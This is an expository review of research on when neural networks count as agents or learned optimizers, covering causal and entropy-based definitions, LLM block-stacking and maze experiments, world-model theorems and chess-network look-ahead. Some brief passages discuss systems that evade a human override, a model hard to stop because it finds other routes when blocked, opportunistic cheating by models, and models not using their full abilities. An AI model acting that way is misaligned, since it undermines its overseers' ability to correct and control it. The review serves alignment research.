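Under the causal definition, whether a neural network is an agent usually depends on whether the observer counts its training as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues require an agent to change its policy if its actions have different effects. A thermostat doesn't do this, and neither, in general, does a **frozen policy**, which is a trained policy whose parameters no longer change. But both count as agents if the observer includes the **creation process**, meaning whatever produced them, such as design, training or evolution.

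### A thermostat and its designers

Suppose someone converts a heater so that it cools the room instead. The existing thermostat will keep switching it on whenever the room is too cold, which makes the room colder. If the designers had known about the conversion, they would probably have built a thermostat that works the other way round. The thermostat alone therefore doesn't adapt, but the thermostat together with its designers does. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. Most trained policies would behave differently only if somebody retrained them in a different environment, so the training process is an agent but the policy it produces generally isn't. People usually change what they do when they learn that the consequences have changed, and an experimenter can simply tell them about the change.

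Kenton and colleagues concede that having to consider where a system came from may seem inconvenient, but they argue that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them. A thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees because somebody wanted it at 20 degrees, and if the heater changes, nothing in the device can adapt to keep it there. Hubinger and colleagues similarly regard a bottle cap as the product of a person's optimization, not as an optimizer.

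The conclusion about frozen policies also follows from a distinction in game theory. A change in the world can affect which policies the players choose only if it happens before they choose. For a frozen network, every change comes after training has fixed its policy. If "policy" means the network's complete rule for turning inputs into actions, a frozen policy therefore fails the test by definition.

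This distinction matters when people want to restrain a system. Kenton and colleagues analyse a case where a person can override the system's actions. The system's best policy depends on when the person overrides it, so the mechanised graph has an arrow from the overriding mechanism to the system's decision rule. Suppose a delivery robot takes a short cut through a car park, and a guard starts turning it back four times out of five. A robot that is still in training may learn to go the long way round, or to cross when the guard is elsewhere, while a robot whose decision rule is frozen will keep trying the short cut.

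However, if the test includes the process that created a system, many more things count as agents. A bottle cap and its designers together count as one, because the designers would have made a wider cap for wider bottles, and so does a liver together with evolution. The rock in the pipe still fails, because nothing selected it for its size. The wider test can therefore distinguish products of selection from accidents, but it can't distinguish among those products, so any successfully trained network passes, whether it plans or has only learned responses that work well.

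The wider test may also identify a goal that belongs to the training process and not to the network. In the CoinRun results that Ward and colleagues analysed, only the agent trained with coins in many places was running to get the coin. The agent trained with the coin always at the far right just ran to the end of the level. Training therefore adapts to where the coin is, and by the causal test the network and its training together pursue the coin, even when the network by itself does not. Inner alignment is about this gap between the network's goal and the combined system's goal, which an observer who looks only at the combined system will miss.

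### Learning with fixed weights

Language models can learn a new rule from examples or feedback in their input while their weights stay the same, which researchers call in-context learning. *Discovering Agents* doesn't discuss this, but its method classifies a bandit algorithm's choice of arm as an agent's decision, even though the algorithm's code stays fixed and only its record of past payouts changes. A network with fixed weights is comparable if its context contains the results of earlier rounds.

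A model needs very little memory to adapt without retraining. The mouse on the ice finds the cheese 70 per cent of the time if it chooses the better side and 30 per cent of the time otherwise. One mouse always chooses the right-hand side. A second mouse repeats its last choice if that choice led to cheese, and switches if it didn't.

| | Better side is right | Better side is left |
|---|---|---|
| First mouse chooses right | 100% | 100% |
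| First mouse finds the cheese | 70% | 30% |
| Second mouse chooses right | 70% | 30% |
| Second mouse finds the cheese | 58% | 58% |

The second mouse leaves the better side after 30 per cent of its choices there and the worse side after 70 per cent, so in the long run it chooses the better side 70 per cent of the time. It also passes the cutting test, because when the experimenter stops its choice from affecting its position, both choices lead to cheese equally often and it picks each side half the time, wherever the cheese is. The mouse does worse than the best policy, so it does not meet the assumptions of Theorem 1, but it changes its behaviour when its actions have different effects, as the informal definition requires.

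Whether the second mouse has changed its *policy* depends on what counts as a trial. If each round is a trial, the mouse's probability of going right changes when the cheese moves. If the whole series of rounds is one trial, the mouse has a single fixed policy that maps histories to choices. A language model in a long conversation can be described either way. Treating each round as a trial is closer to what Kenton and colleagues have in mind. It is also more useful for safety, because a model that finds another method after discovering mid-task that somebody has blocked its usual one is hard to stop, whether or not its weights have changed.

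A chess network that plays a different move when a bishop stands on a different square is responding to new input, but it isn't adapting in this sense, because the bishop still moves diagonally. To test for adaptation, an experimenter would have to change what an action does, for instance by making the command "up" move a model down. The experimenter could announce the change or let the model infer it from the results. The second method gives better evidence, because an announcement might only trigger a response that the model learned in training.

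### Nearly identical policies with different scores

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) doesn't require a policy to change, but it covers only the situations the policy encounters. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two almost identical policies can therefore get very different scores.

Suppose a building has two doors, each leading to its own row of ten junctions, and at every junction one of two turns earns a point. Two robots follow the same rule inside. Behind the left door they always take the turn that earns the point, and behind the right door they toss a coin at every junction. The first robot enters by the left door and the second by the right. The robots would act alike at all 20 junctions and differ only in which door they choose, but the first has a MEG of 10 × ln 2, or 6.9, for earning points, and the second has a MEG of 0. With a hundred junctions in each row, the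 scores would be 69 and 0. A developer who measured only the second robot would conclude that it didn't pursue points. That would be wrong if the right door were locked, because the robot would then enter by the left door and take every turn that earns a point.

A high score can also mislead, because a goal may fit everything a system has done without being the goal it pursues under other conditions. If all the cheese in a mouse's surroundings is yellow and the mouse always goes to it, the mouse scores 0.69 per trial for both "wants cheese" and "wants yellow things". More observations under the same conditions will never distinguish the two goals.

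An experimenter can test whether the mouse's goal is cheese or yellow things by putting white cheese on one side and a yellow sponge on the other in half the trials, and keeping the yellow cheese in the rest. If the mouse always picks the cheese, its score for cheese stays at 0.69. Its score for yellow things falls to 0, because it reaches the yellow thing in only half of all trials, which is no better than chance. If every trial had white cheese and a yellow sponge, the mouse would always avoid yellow, and it would again score 0.69 for both because MEG does not distinguish seeking something from avoiding it.

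MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring behaviour under interventions could distinguish true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work. Such a measurement would also remove the anomaly of the two doors, because an experimenter who started each robot at each door would get the same pair of scores for both robots. The policies could stay frozen throughout, since the test is whether one goal keeps predicting their choices as the surroundings change. This seems a better question to ask about a trained network than whether its complete input-output rule would change, because its answer isn't settled in advance.

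Interventions still show only how a system responds to what the experimenter thinks to try. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal. But that result assumes that the agent maximises its utility, generalises perfectly to new environments and sees everything relevant, and that the observer can freely design the environments. Arghal and colleagues doubt that language models meet these conditions. They also cite a 2025 paper by Bellot, Richens and Everitt, which proves that an observer can infer less about a system's goals when the system's internal model of the world differs from the real world.

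### Whether models use the abilities they have

Everitt and colleagues tested language models with fixed weights on block-stacking tasks, giving each model its goal in the prompt. The models were Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The four tasks each used three, four or five blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high.

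| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks, then build the tallest tower it can from two of them | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Read the heights, then divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible | Listing, evaluating and selecting arrangements |
| Plan and execute | Solve the same problem and build the towers | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
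| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights | All of the above |

The measurements contain random errors with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height. A single reading of an 8-centimetre block is therefore typically off by about 0.8 centimetres, and the average of sixteen readings by about 0.2. In the last two tasks, the environment also replaces one action in five with a random one and sometimes adds an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to its reply.

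Everitt and colleagues ran each model thirty times on every task and on a test of each separate ability. From the ability test results, they simulated 10,000 attempts by a model that used its abilities fully, and gave that level of performance a score of 1. A score of 0 is the performance of a model that chooses blocks or arrangements at random.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Both appeared to score slightly below 1 on the information-gathering and combined tasks, but the gap was within the margin of error. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then built a poor pair of towers using only the measurements it already had.

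The scores differ from ordinary performance. No model solved the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on it because they built towers about as well in the full task as in isolation. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they built almost perfectly in isolation but did no better than the other models in the full task.

A low score could have causes other than a lack of effort. One is that models get worse as a conversation grows longer, so the researchers tested the Gemini models by leading them through the steps one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better that way than when they had to organise the whole task themselves, so length doesn't fully explain the shortfall. Another possible cause is poor planning. In the logs, the models nearly always had the right approach, though they needed a hint that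 their first arrangement might not be the best. It is harder to rule out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, and a model that takes few measurements could be serving that goal well. Everitt and colleagues accept this and say they measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt.

Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when told to "really go for it" and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, its towers were far shorter than its measuring ability allowed.

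The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks and, apart from the Gemini models, in a test of how readily a model would rebuild a fallen tower. This suggests that the method measures a fairly stable property of a model, at least when the model is stacking blocks. Rajcic and Søgaard think separating ability from willingness could in theory deal with cases such as the stone that can't move. The formula doesn't quite do so, because the stone's best performance is the same as random performance, which makes its score zero divided by zero.

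These results show that a model can take up a goal from its prompt and keep pursuing it after random disturbances, with no change to its weights. They are weaker evidence of adaptation in the causal sense. The disturbances had the same probability throughout each run, and the environment reported each one as it happened. No command's effect changed permanently, so no model had to discover that its actions had new effects. A low score doesn't show that a model can't adapt either, since it might adapt well and still take too few measurements.

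### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues varied the environment more systematically. They gave GPT-OSS-20B 300 grids, which were between 7 and 15 squares wide and ranged from open ground to dense mazes. The model saw the complete grid as text, chose one move at a time, and attempted each grid ten times. The researchers compared its moves with those of an optimal policy. The share of optimal moves fell from 97 per cent on the smallest grids to 79 per cent on the largest, and from 100 per cent on open ground to 67 per cent in the densest mazes.

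The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start with the goal, none of which made the task harder. Neither the model's success rate nor its accuracy changed significantly, so the model had not simply learned to head for a particular corner, as the CoinRun agent had.

The experiments with keys come closer to the causal definition, because they change what an action achieves. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the same frozen network picked it up in only 17 per cent of runs. But the model could see whether there was a door, so a fixed rule such as "fetch the key if there is a door" would produce the same result.

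Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model's remaining attraction to useless keys comes from associations it learned in training, since keys usually mean progress in games. The prompt is another possible cause. Even when the grid had no door, the prompt explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the model needs the key to open a door. When two routes were equally short, the model preferred the one with a key, but part of that preference may be for one side of the grid, since the paper doesn't report how often the model took the same route when there was no key.

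A model can make a wrong move because it represents the grid incorrectly or because it is not pursuing the goal. To distinguish these causes, the researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. A probe with one hidden layer identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. On 11-by-11 grids it reached 75.7 per cent, compared with 39.1 per cent for a simpler linear probe. On average, the hidden-layer probe placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58 per cent would have been right on the grid the probe reconstructed.

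That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two of the four possible moves are optimal when the goal lies diagonally across open ground. Many random moves would therefore also be optimal on a slightly mistaken map. Overall, the model's moves were optimal more often on the real grid (87 per cent) than on the reconstructed one (82.5 per cent), so the reconstruction is at best a rough copy of the information the model acts on.

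Another decoder predicted the model's next ten moves from the same kind of activity. It got the next move right 66.5 per cent of the time using activity from after the model had written out its reasoning, and 41.5 per cent using activity from before, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. For longer sequences, activity from before the reasoning was more informative, and the decoder got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. Some information about the route therefore seems to be present before the model starts to reason. Guessing is a weak baseline, though, because routes often contain several identical moves in a row.

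To find out whether the model uses this information, the researchers replaced some of its internal activity with activity from a grid in which they had moved the model or the goal. Replacing the activity in a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Replacing it in all the layers at once did change the move when the researchers did this at the part of the text that describes the grid or just before the answer. The researchers could use probes to recover some information about the grid and the plan from single layers, but the experiment did not show that the model's choice depends on the contents of any one of those layers.

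The most direct evidence about learning from experience comes from a version of the maze task that Arghal and colleagues abandoned. It hid each part of the grid until the model came within three squares of it, so the model had to remember what it had found. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls, retraced its steps and headed for dead ends it had already seen, even though its input included its full history, and more reasoning didn't help. GPT-5.1-Thinking, one of OpenAI's strongest models in late 2025, avoided the walls but made the other two mistakes. Arghal and colleagues suggest that training on subjects such as mathematics and programming had not prepared the models for mazes. They reported no success rates for this version, and later models may do better. The most direct test of whether a model adapts without retraining would be to change what a command does and leave the model to discover the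 change, but neither they nor Everitt and colleagues did this.

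## Whether agent-like behaviour implies search inside

Suppose a language model in a maze worked out from its results alone that the command "up" now moved it down, and changed its route. It would be an agent by Kenton and colleagues' informal definition. But its behaviour wouldn't show whether it was an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because it might have adapted by searching through options or by some simpler method it had learned in training. If nearly all systems that behave this way search internally, the behavioural tests are also an easy way to find learned optimizers. If many don't, a high score shows only that a goal predicts the system well.

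Outputs alone can't show whether a system searches internally, since different programs can produce the same outputs. *Behavior versus structure*, an introductory page on agent foundations research, gives the example of sorting algorithms. Bubble sort repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, while quicksort keeps splitting the list into smaller and larger items. Both return the same sorted list. But for 1,000 shuffled items, bubble sort needs about 500,000 comparisons and quicksort about 11,000, so a limit of 50,000 comparisons would exclude bubble sort. Attempts to infer structure from behaviour mostly depend on adding limits like this.

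### The agent structure problem

The **agent structure problem** is the question of when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like internal structure. In a 2019 forum question, Scott Garrabrant suggested that an agent-like structure might consist of a world model, a goal, and a search for an output that the model predicts will achieve the goal. His question is the earliest post in LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Agent-Structure Problem* (2026).

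The obvious counterexample is a giant lookup table, which pairs every possible history of observations with an action. If someone wrote down what a chess master would play after every possible sequence of moves, the table would play as well as the master without any search. Garrabrant didn't accept this as a refutation, because filling in the table might require an agent. His longer version of the conjecture places the agent-like structure in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought the program to the observer's attention.

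The longer version is more plausible but much less useful for finding learned optimizers. Every trained network has a training procedure in its causal history, and Hubinger and colleagues count that procedure as an optimizer. This version could therefore be true even if no trained network performed search. The causal test that includes the creation process has the same weakness, because any successfully trained network passes it.

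In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, John Wentworth (2022) sought a theorem about a system's internal structure. It would show that if a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small share of their possible states, it very probably contains a world model and a search process. Another researcher, Thomas Kwa, had offered $5,000 to anyone who stated and proved such a theorem before Wentworth did.

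Wentworth defines a search process as a separate part of the system that receives a problem, returns a plan, and has no other contact with the rest. It doesn't have to try every possible action, but it must accept a fairly broad range of goals. Hubinger and colleagues require only one objective, so a network that could search only for chess wins might meet their definition but not his. Wentworth doesn't give credit for proofs that a system behaves *as if* it had these parts. He accepts a proof that uses any mathematical framework that plausibly describes the real world, but a disproof has to rule out all such frameworks.

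Alex Flint, commenting on the post, described a planner in which nobody could find a world model, because it never stores an overall picture of the world. It starts with a plan and samples several possible world models. It scores each model by how well it fits the evidence, adjusts the plan slightly to do better under each one, giving more weight to the better-fitting models, and then repeats the process. In the long run it reaches the same plan as a planner that first works out what the world is like, but it generally needs more computation. Flint thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version has to separate modelling from planning.

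His example is a bigger problem for Wentworth's separate modules than for the internal-search definition, because the planner still improves a plan step by step against an objective, which is a kind of search.

### Limits on size and breadth

In 2024, Alex Altair and colleagues outlined what a theorem linking agent-like behaviour to agent-like structure might look like. They exclude lookup tables mainly by limiting the length of a system's description. A table for a system that receives one bit per step needs 2³⁰⁰ rows after 300 steps, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any system that behaves the same way and fits into a real computer must compress the table, and they hope that good compression requires agent-like structure. The limit must still be loose enough to allow at least one real agent.

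Whether agent-like behaviour implies internal search also depends on the range of environments. If they are all mazes without loops, a system can solve every one by following the left-hand wall, without a model or plan. Simple rules like this would fail across a wider range of environments.

Altair and colleagues hoped for a result of the form

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n),

where struct(π) is a policy's degree of agent-like structure, from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent. The allowance ε depends on how long the policy has run (t), how far it falls short of ideal performance (δ), and the limit on its length (n). Ideally ε would shrink towards zero as t grows and δ falls. They didn't call this a conjecture, because nobody has yet defined "struct" or most of the other terms, and they said that a disproof would be just as exciting as a proof.

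A compact system that achieves a broad range of goals may still not use search. Suppose an environment has 20 states, and a goal is a list of ten states to visit in order. There are about 10 trillion such goals, far too many to store a plan for each. But a table that gives the next move for each pair of present state and target state has only 400 rows. A system can use this table to achieve every goal without ever comparing two options, by looking up each move towards the current target and then going on to the next target. To exclude such a system, a theorem would need goals that can't be divided up this way.

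### Adaptation requires a causal model

Some theorems show that certain behaviour implies a world model inside the system, but they don't show that the system performs a search. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that is told how its environment has changed and must choose well without retraining. They prove that if the agent chooses optimally after every change of a certain kind, a researcher can reconstruct the environment's causal graph and all its probabilities from the agent's choices.

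The proof uses the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a doctor has to choose one policy for a whole ward, and treating everyone is best if more than half the patients have a disease. A researcher tells the doctor that a drug has already cured a random share c of the sick. If the disease rate was p, it is now p(1 − c). A doctor who stops treating at c = 3/8 must have known that p was 0.8, because 0.8 × 5/8 = 1/2.

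The researcher can find causes in the same way. Suppose the doctor's switching point is 3/8 for a ward where everyone is made to smoke and 1/6 for a ward where nobody is allowed to. The disease rates are then 80 and 60 per cent, so the researcher can infer from the doctor's choices alone that smoking raises the risk by 20 percentage points.

Richens and Everitt make several assumptions:

- The agent copes with changes to every variable that influences its utility, including variables it can't observe, and with random mixtures of such changes.
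- No single policy is best whatever the environment is like.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility.
- The environment isn't one of a few finely balanced exceptions, for instance one where a variable changes how spread out the results are but not their average.

If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the researcher recovers an approximate model and may miss weak causal links. For small shortfalls, the error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good policies after such changes.

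This bears directly on the causal definition of agency, which Richens and Everitt adopt. A system that changes its policy when its actions have different effects must contain some information about causes, and one that always changes it well must contain nearly all the relevant information. However, the third assumption excludes most control problems, even the mouse on the ice, because the mouse's choice affects where it ends up. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases but haven't proved it.

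### Pursuing many goals requires a predictive model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that act on their environment and must handle many goals within that one environment. They use "world model" to mean an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The term is loose, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses that range from video generators to learned simulators.

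They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe its state fully and get from any state to any other, and that its rules don't change. Goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or choices between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. A researcher who knows how the agent would act for each goal can then estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

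√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

If P is ½ and the agent does at least half as well as an optimal agent on sequences of 101 subgoals, the error is at most 0.1. With sequences of 10,001, it is at most 0.01. So even a rather unreliable agent must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

The proof again relies on the point where the agent switches goals. Suppose the mouse on the ice moves as it intends three times in four, and must attempt the same move 100 times, returning to its starting square after each attempt. The researcher offers it a choice of two goals: succeed at most r times, or succeed more than r times. If r is 70, the second goal has about an 85 per cent chance of success, so a good agent pursues it. If r is 80, the first goal is better, with about a 90 per cent chance. An optimal mouse switches near the median, which is 75, so the researcher can infer that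 the probability is about 0.75. The 400-row table couldn't produce this choice, because it contains only routes.

Agents that care only about the next step don't need such a model. To have the best chance of getting the cheese on its next move, the mouse has to know which move is best, but not how likely that move is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that a researcher can learn nothing about the exact probabilities from the policy of an optimal agent of this kind.

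They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every goal length, their agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent can't fully observe. It also extends the theorem to less general agents, since goals that combine only two alternatives are enough.

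### A world model is not yet search

In these theorems, a world model is "in" the agent only in the sense that the policy contains enough information for a researcher to work the model out. A program that plans every move from scratch has the same policy as a huge table that stores the program's answer for every goal and history. The researcher therefore recovers the same world model from both, although only the program searches. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

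No theorem about policies alone can distinguish the table from the planner, because its premises hold for the table whenever they hold for the planner. By Wentworth's standard, these results therefore don't count as progress towards agent-like structure. They do rule out the hope that training could produce a very general agent that knows little about how its world works. A very general agent has the information that a search would need. Whether it searches depends on how it stores and uses that information, and we can find out only by adding limits on size and computation or by looking inside.

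### Grandmaster chess without a search program

For decades, strong chess programs searched through millions of positions. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks that had no search program to imitate the evaluations of Stockfish 16, a conventional engine that does search. The training data covered 10 million games and 15 billion evaluations. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess.

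The network was trained on more than 50 evaluations per parameter, so it couldn't simply have memorised them. It compressed the results of Stockfish's searches into a much smaller form that also works on new positions, though it didn't match Stockfish perfectly. This shows that a system can play excellent chess without running a search program, but the network could still carry out a short search within its layers. Researchers have to examine its internal activity to find out whether it does.

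### How Leela looks ahead

The best evidence comes from Leela, the chess network whose look-ahead is sometimes overridden by a preference for safe play. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) started with 900,000 puzzles. They discarded those that Leela got wrong and those that a weaker network could solve, because simple patterns might be enough to solve the easier ones. That left about 22,500. Below, the "third move" is the player's next move after the opponent's reply.

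Leela has separate internal activity for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position, then copied the activity for one square from the altered run into the original. If the network did not use information about future moves, the square where the third move lands should matter no more than most others. In the tenth layer, replacing that square's activity lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. The largest effect among the 61 squares with no special role averaged 0.55.

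The researchers also found a route by which this information reaches the decision. One component in the twelfth layer often passes information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Cutting this link, one of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other components follow the movement of particular pieces (including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks) and seem to help work out what a piece could do after a future move. A simple probe could also read the third move from the network's activity with 92 per cent accuracy. A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), identified more components involved in look-ahead.

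These interventions make it hard to describe Leela as a list of reactions to the present position. But the puzzles were chosen to require look-ahead, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela uses it everywhere. The effects were also weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, which happened in 17 per cent of the selected puzzles but 53 per cent of the original ones. More importantly, a network could follow one good line of moves without comparing several lines and choosing the best.

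### Whether Leela compares its options

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined how a newer Leela network handles alternative moves. They approximated its layers with a large number of simpler units called features, many of which have a clear meaning, such as "an opposing rook defends this square". For each of the network's two most probable moves, they found the 100 features with the most influence on that move's probability. On average, the two sets shared about 13 features, or 7 per cent of all the distinct features in the two sets combined. When one move was much more probable than the other, the overlap was under 2 per cent.

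This looks like a network that evaluates its candidate moves side by side. However, Leela's design encourages separate pathways anyway, because it calculates each move's score from the squares the piece leaves and lands on. A network that used only a different rule of thumb for each move might show the same pattern.

One of Lin and colleagues' positions contains both kinds of evidence. White can give checkmate by taking a pawn with the queen, and Black's rook doesn't defend the pawn. When the researchers altered the network's activity as if the rook did defend it, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.8 to 9.3 per cent. So the network's choice of move depends partly on whether the opponent could recapture. But even before this change, the network gave another move a higher probability, 35.8 per cent. Removing one of White's pawns, which has no part in the checkmate, raised the probability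 of the mating move to 91.7 per cent. A program that tried every legal move and checked for mate would find the mating move with or without that pawn.

Sandmann and colleagues find further evidence against a complete search in the positions where Leela abandons the right move. Of these, 87 per cent involve a sacrifice and 46 per cent lead to checkmate. The network nearly always predicts a better result after the correct move, so a few lines of code that tried both moves and compared the predictions would nearly always choose it.

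Leela learns to predict which moves its search program will spend most time on. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the failed puzzles, it spent an average of 93 per cent of its time on the correct move, so the training objective does not explain the failures. They suggest that the network's preference for safe moves serves it well in ordinary games and carries over to rare positions where that preference is wrong. Other chess networks have narrow habits too. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes a component in a small network called Maia-3 whose distinctive role is to suppress aimless knight moves.

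Leela is a borderline case under the internal-search definition. It represents future moves and uses them, which is more than a lookup table does, but nobody has shown that it generates alternatives and chooses among them using an objective it represents internally. Leela also learned by imitating a search program, so its look-ahead is little evidence about whether training would produce search in a network that had no such example to copy.

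Sokoban is a better test of that. In this puzzle the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. Sandmann and colleagues cite two studies that found planning inside networks that play Sokoban, by Bush and colleagues (2025) and Taufeeque and colleagues (2026). Bush and colleagues studied model-free reinforcement learning, which trains a network by reward without giving it a planner or a model of the game. That is close to the situation Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019, where planning emerges although nobody designed it. But in Sokoban, as in chess, planning is unusually useful.

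### Language models as tables of shallow circuits

*LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, a forum post of March 2026, argues that large language models are capable without being agents inside. In 2019 its author would have expected systems this capable to be almost uncontrollable optimizers that pursued their goals ruthlessly, but the models of early 2026 didn't seem to behave that way.

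The post attributes this to an enormous number of small circuits stored in the language model, each of which does a limited amount of step-by-step computation. The circuits overlap in the same parameters, so a network can hold many more of them than it has neurons. A quick, shallow process selects the circuits that suit the current text, and their outputs are similar enough that one circuit can continue from another's. The author's evidence is informal. Models often seem to try one strategy after another without using the details of a failure to devise a better one, and their attempts to cheat look opportunistic rather than part of a larger plan.

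If this is right, aligning a model mostly means finding the bad circuits and weakening them. The author guesses, very speculatively, that a model with a trillion parameters contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits, and that thorough safety training could check nearly all of them.

Commenters accepted much of the description but not the conclusions. Several pointed out that shallow parts can combine into a deep system. Logic gates are as shallow as circuits can be, yet any computer program, including a chess engine, can be built from them. A program can be misaligned even though no single gate can be, so checking the circuits one at a time wouldn't show what they do together. One commenter believed that human thought also comes from crude mechanisms that achieve impressive things in combination.

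The author also thought that limited memory would make a general search very awkward, because a model has to squeeze its intermediate results into the next token, which carries only about ten bits. A commenter replied that later steps can also read the model's internal activity at earlier positions in the text, which holds far more than ten bits. Each such reading has to go from a lower layer to a higher one, so a model with about 100 layers can chain only a limited number of them before it has to write a result into a token. The bottleneck therefore does limit long calculations, but it is much wider than the author assumed.

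*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) makes a related claim, that a model succeeds at a task only if its training data contained sufficiently similar tasks. If so, the rarity of a task should predict failure better for models than for people. One test is to change the rules of chess slightly, which makes the game much rarer but hardly more difficult. However, the prediction depends on what counts as similar. If a model solves an unfamiliar problem by combining familiar steps in a new order, a defender of the theory can count every step as similar, while an opponent can say that choosing the order took a search.

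The March post acknowledges that written reasoning complicates the picture, because it lets a model do much more computation in sequence. Written reasoning may also be where search is easiest to find. In Everitt and colleagues' block-stacking tasks, a model could write out several arrangements, work out the height of each and choose the best. A shallow circuit might produce each step, but together the steps list options and score them against a goal. Whether this makes the model an optimizer depends on whether its own notes count as part of the system. A researcher who examined only the computation behind a single token could miss the search.

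## What each definition says about how common learned optimizers are

**Prevalence** is the share of a stated population of systems that meets a given definition of optimizer or agent. The claim that "most advanced AI systems will be learned optimizers" therefore has no definite meaning without both a definition and a population. The population could be every function that a network of a given design can compute, the networks that perform well on some task, or the networks that training produces. These populations can differ greatly. With almost all parameter settings, a chess network plays terribly, but a successful training run produces one that plays well.

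Theproportion of systems that count as goal-directed can depend on the population chosen, even in a simple example. Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and goes one way or the other. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better than chance a goal predicts the mouse's choices. We count a mouse as goal-directed if its MEG towards the cheese is at least 0.19, the score of a mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. If the population is the four possible deterministic policies, half qualify. If it also includes mice that choose at random, with every pair of probabilities equally likely, only 16 per cent qualify. If it contains only mice trained until they nearly always find the cheese, all of them qualify.

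### Four policies and three targets

The choice of criterion matters just as much. MacDermott and colleagues let the observer choose the target variables, which are the ones the mouse's supposed utility function can depend on. The table gives the MEG of each deterministic policy for three choices of target.

| Policy | Getting the cheese | Final position | Cheese's location and final position |
|---|---|---|---|
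| Towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always right | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time, which is no better than chance, so its MEG towards the cheese is 0. A mouse that follows the cheese likewise has a MEG of 0 towards its final position. If the utility function can depend on both the cheese's location and the mouse's position, it can reward exactly what any of the four policies does, which is the triviality problem again. The prevalence of goal-directed policies is therefore 50 per cent if utility depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, 50 per cent (the other two policies) if it depends only on the mouse's final position, and 100 per cent if it can depend on both locations.

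Under the internal-search definition, no policy counts as a learned optimizer if each is a table with two entries, one for each location of the cheese. Looking up an entry doesn't involve comparing options, and Hubinger and colleagues say that a model which learns the output for every input separately will never be a learned optimizer. But a mouse could also follow the first policy by imagining both moves and choosing the one that leads to cheese. That mouse would be searching, even though it would behave the same way.

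The causal definition also gives zero, because a frozen table doesn't change when its actions have different effects. The figure rises to 100 per cent if the observer includes the process that created the tables, and that process would have produced a different table if the effects had been different.

### What compression arguments assume

*Institutional AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for governing AI systems, still bases its case for expecting learned optimizers in capable systems partly on compression. A search program is short and can handle varied situations, and some tasks require planning, which benefits from search.

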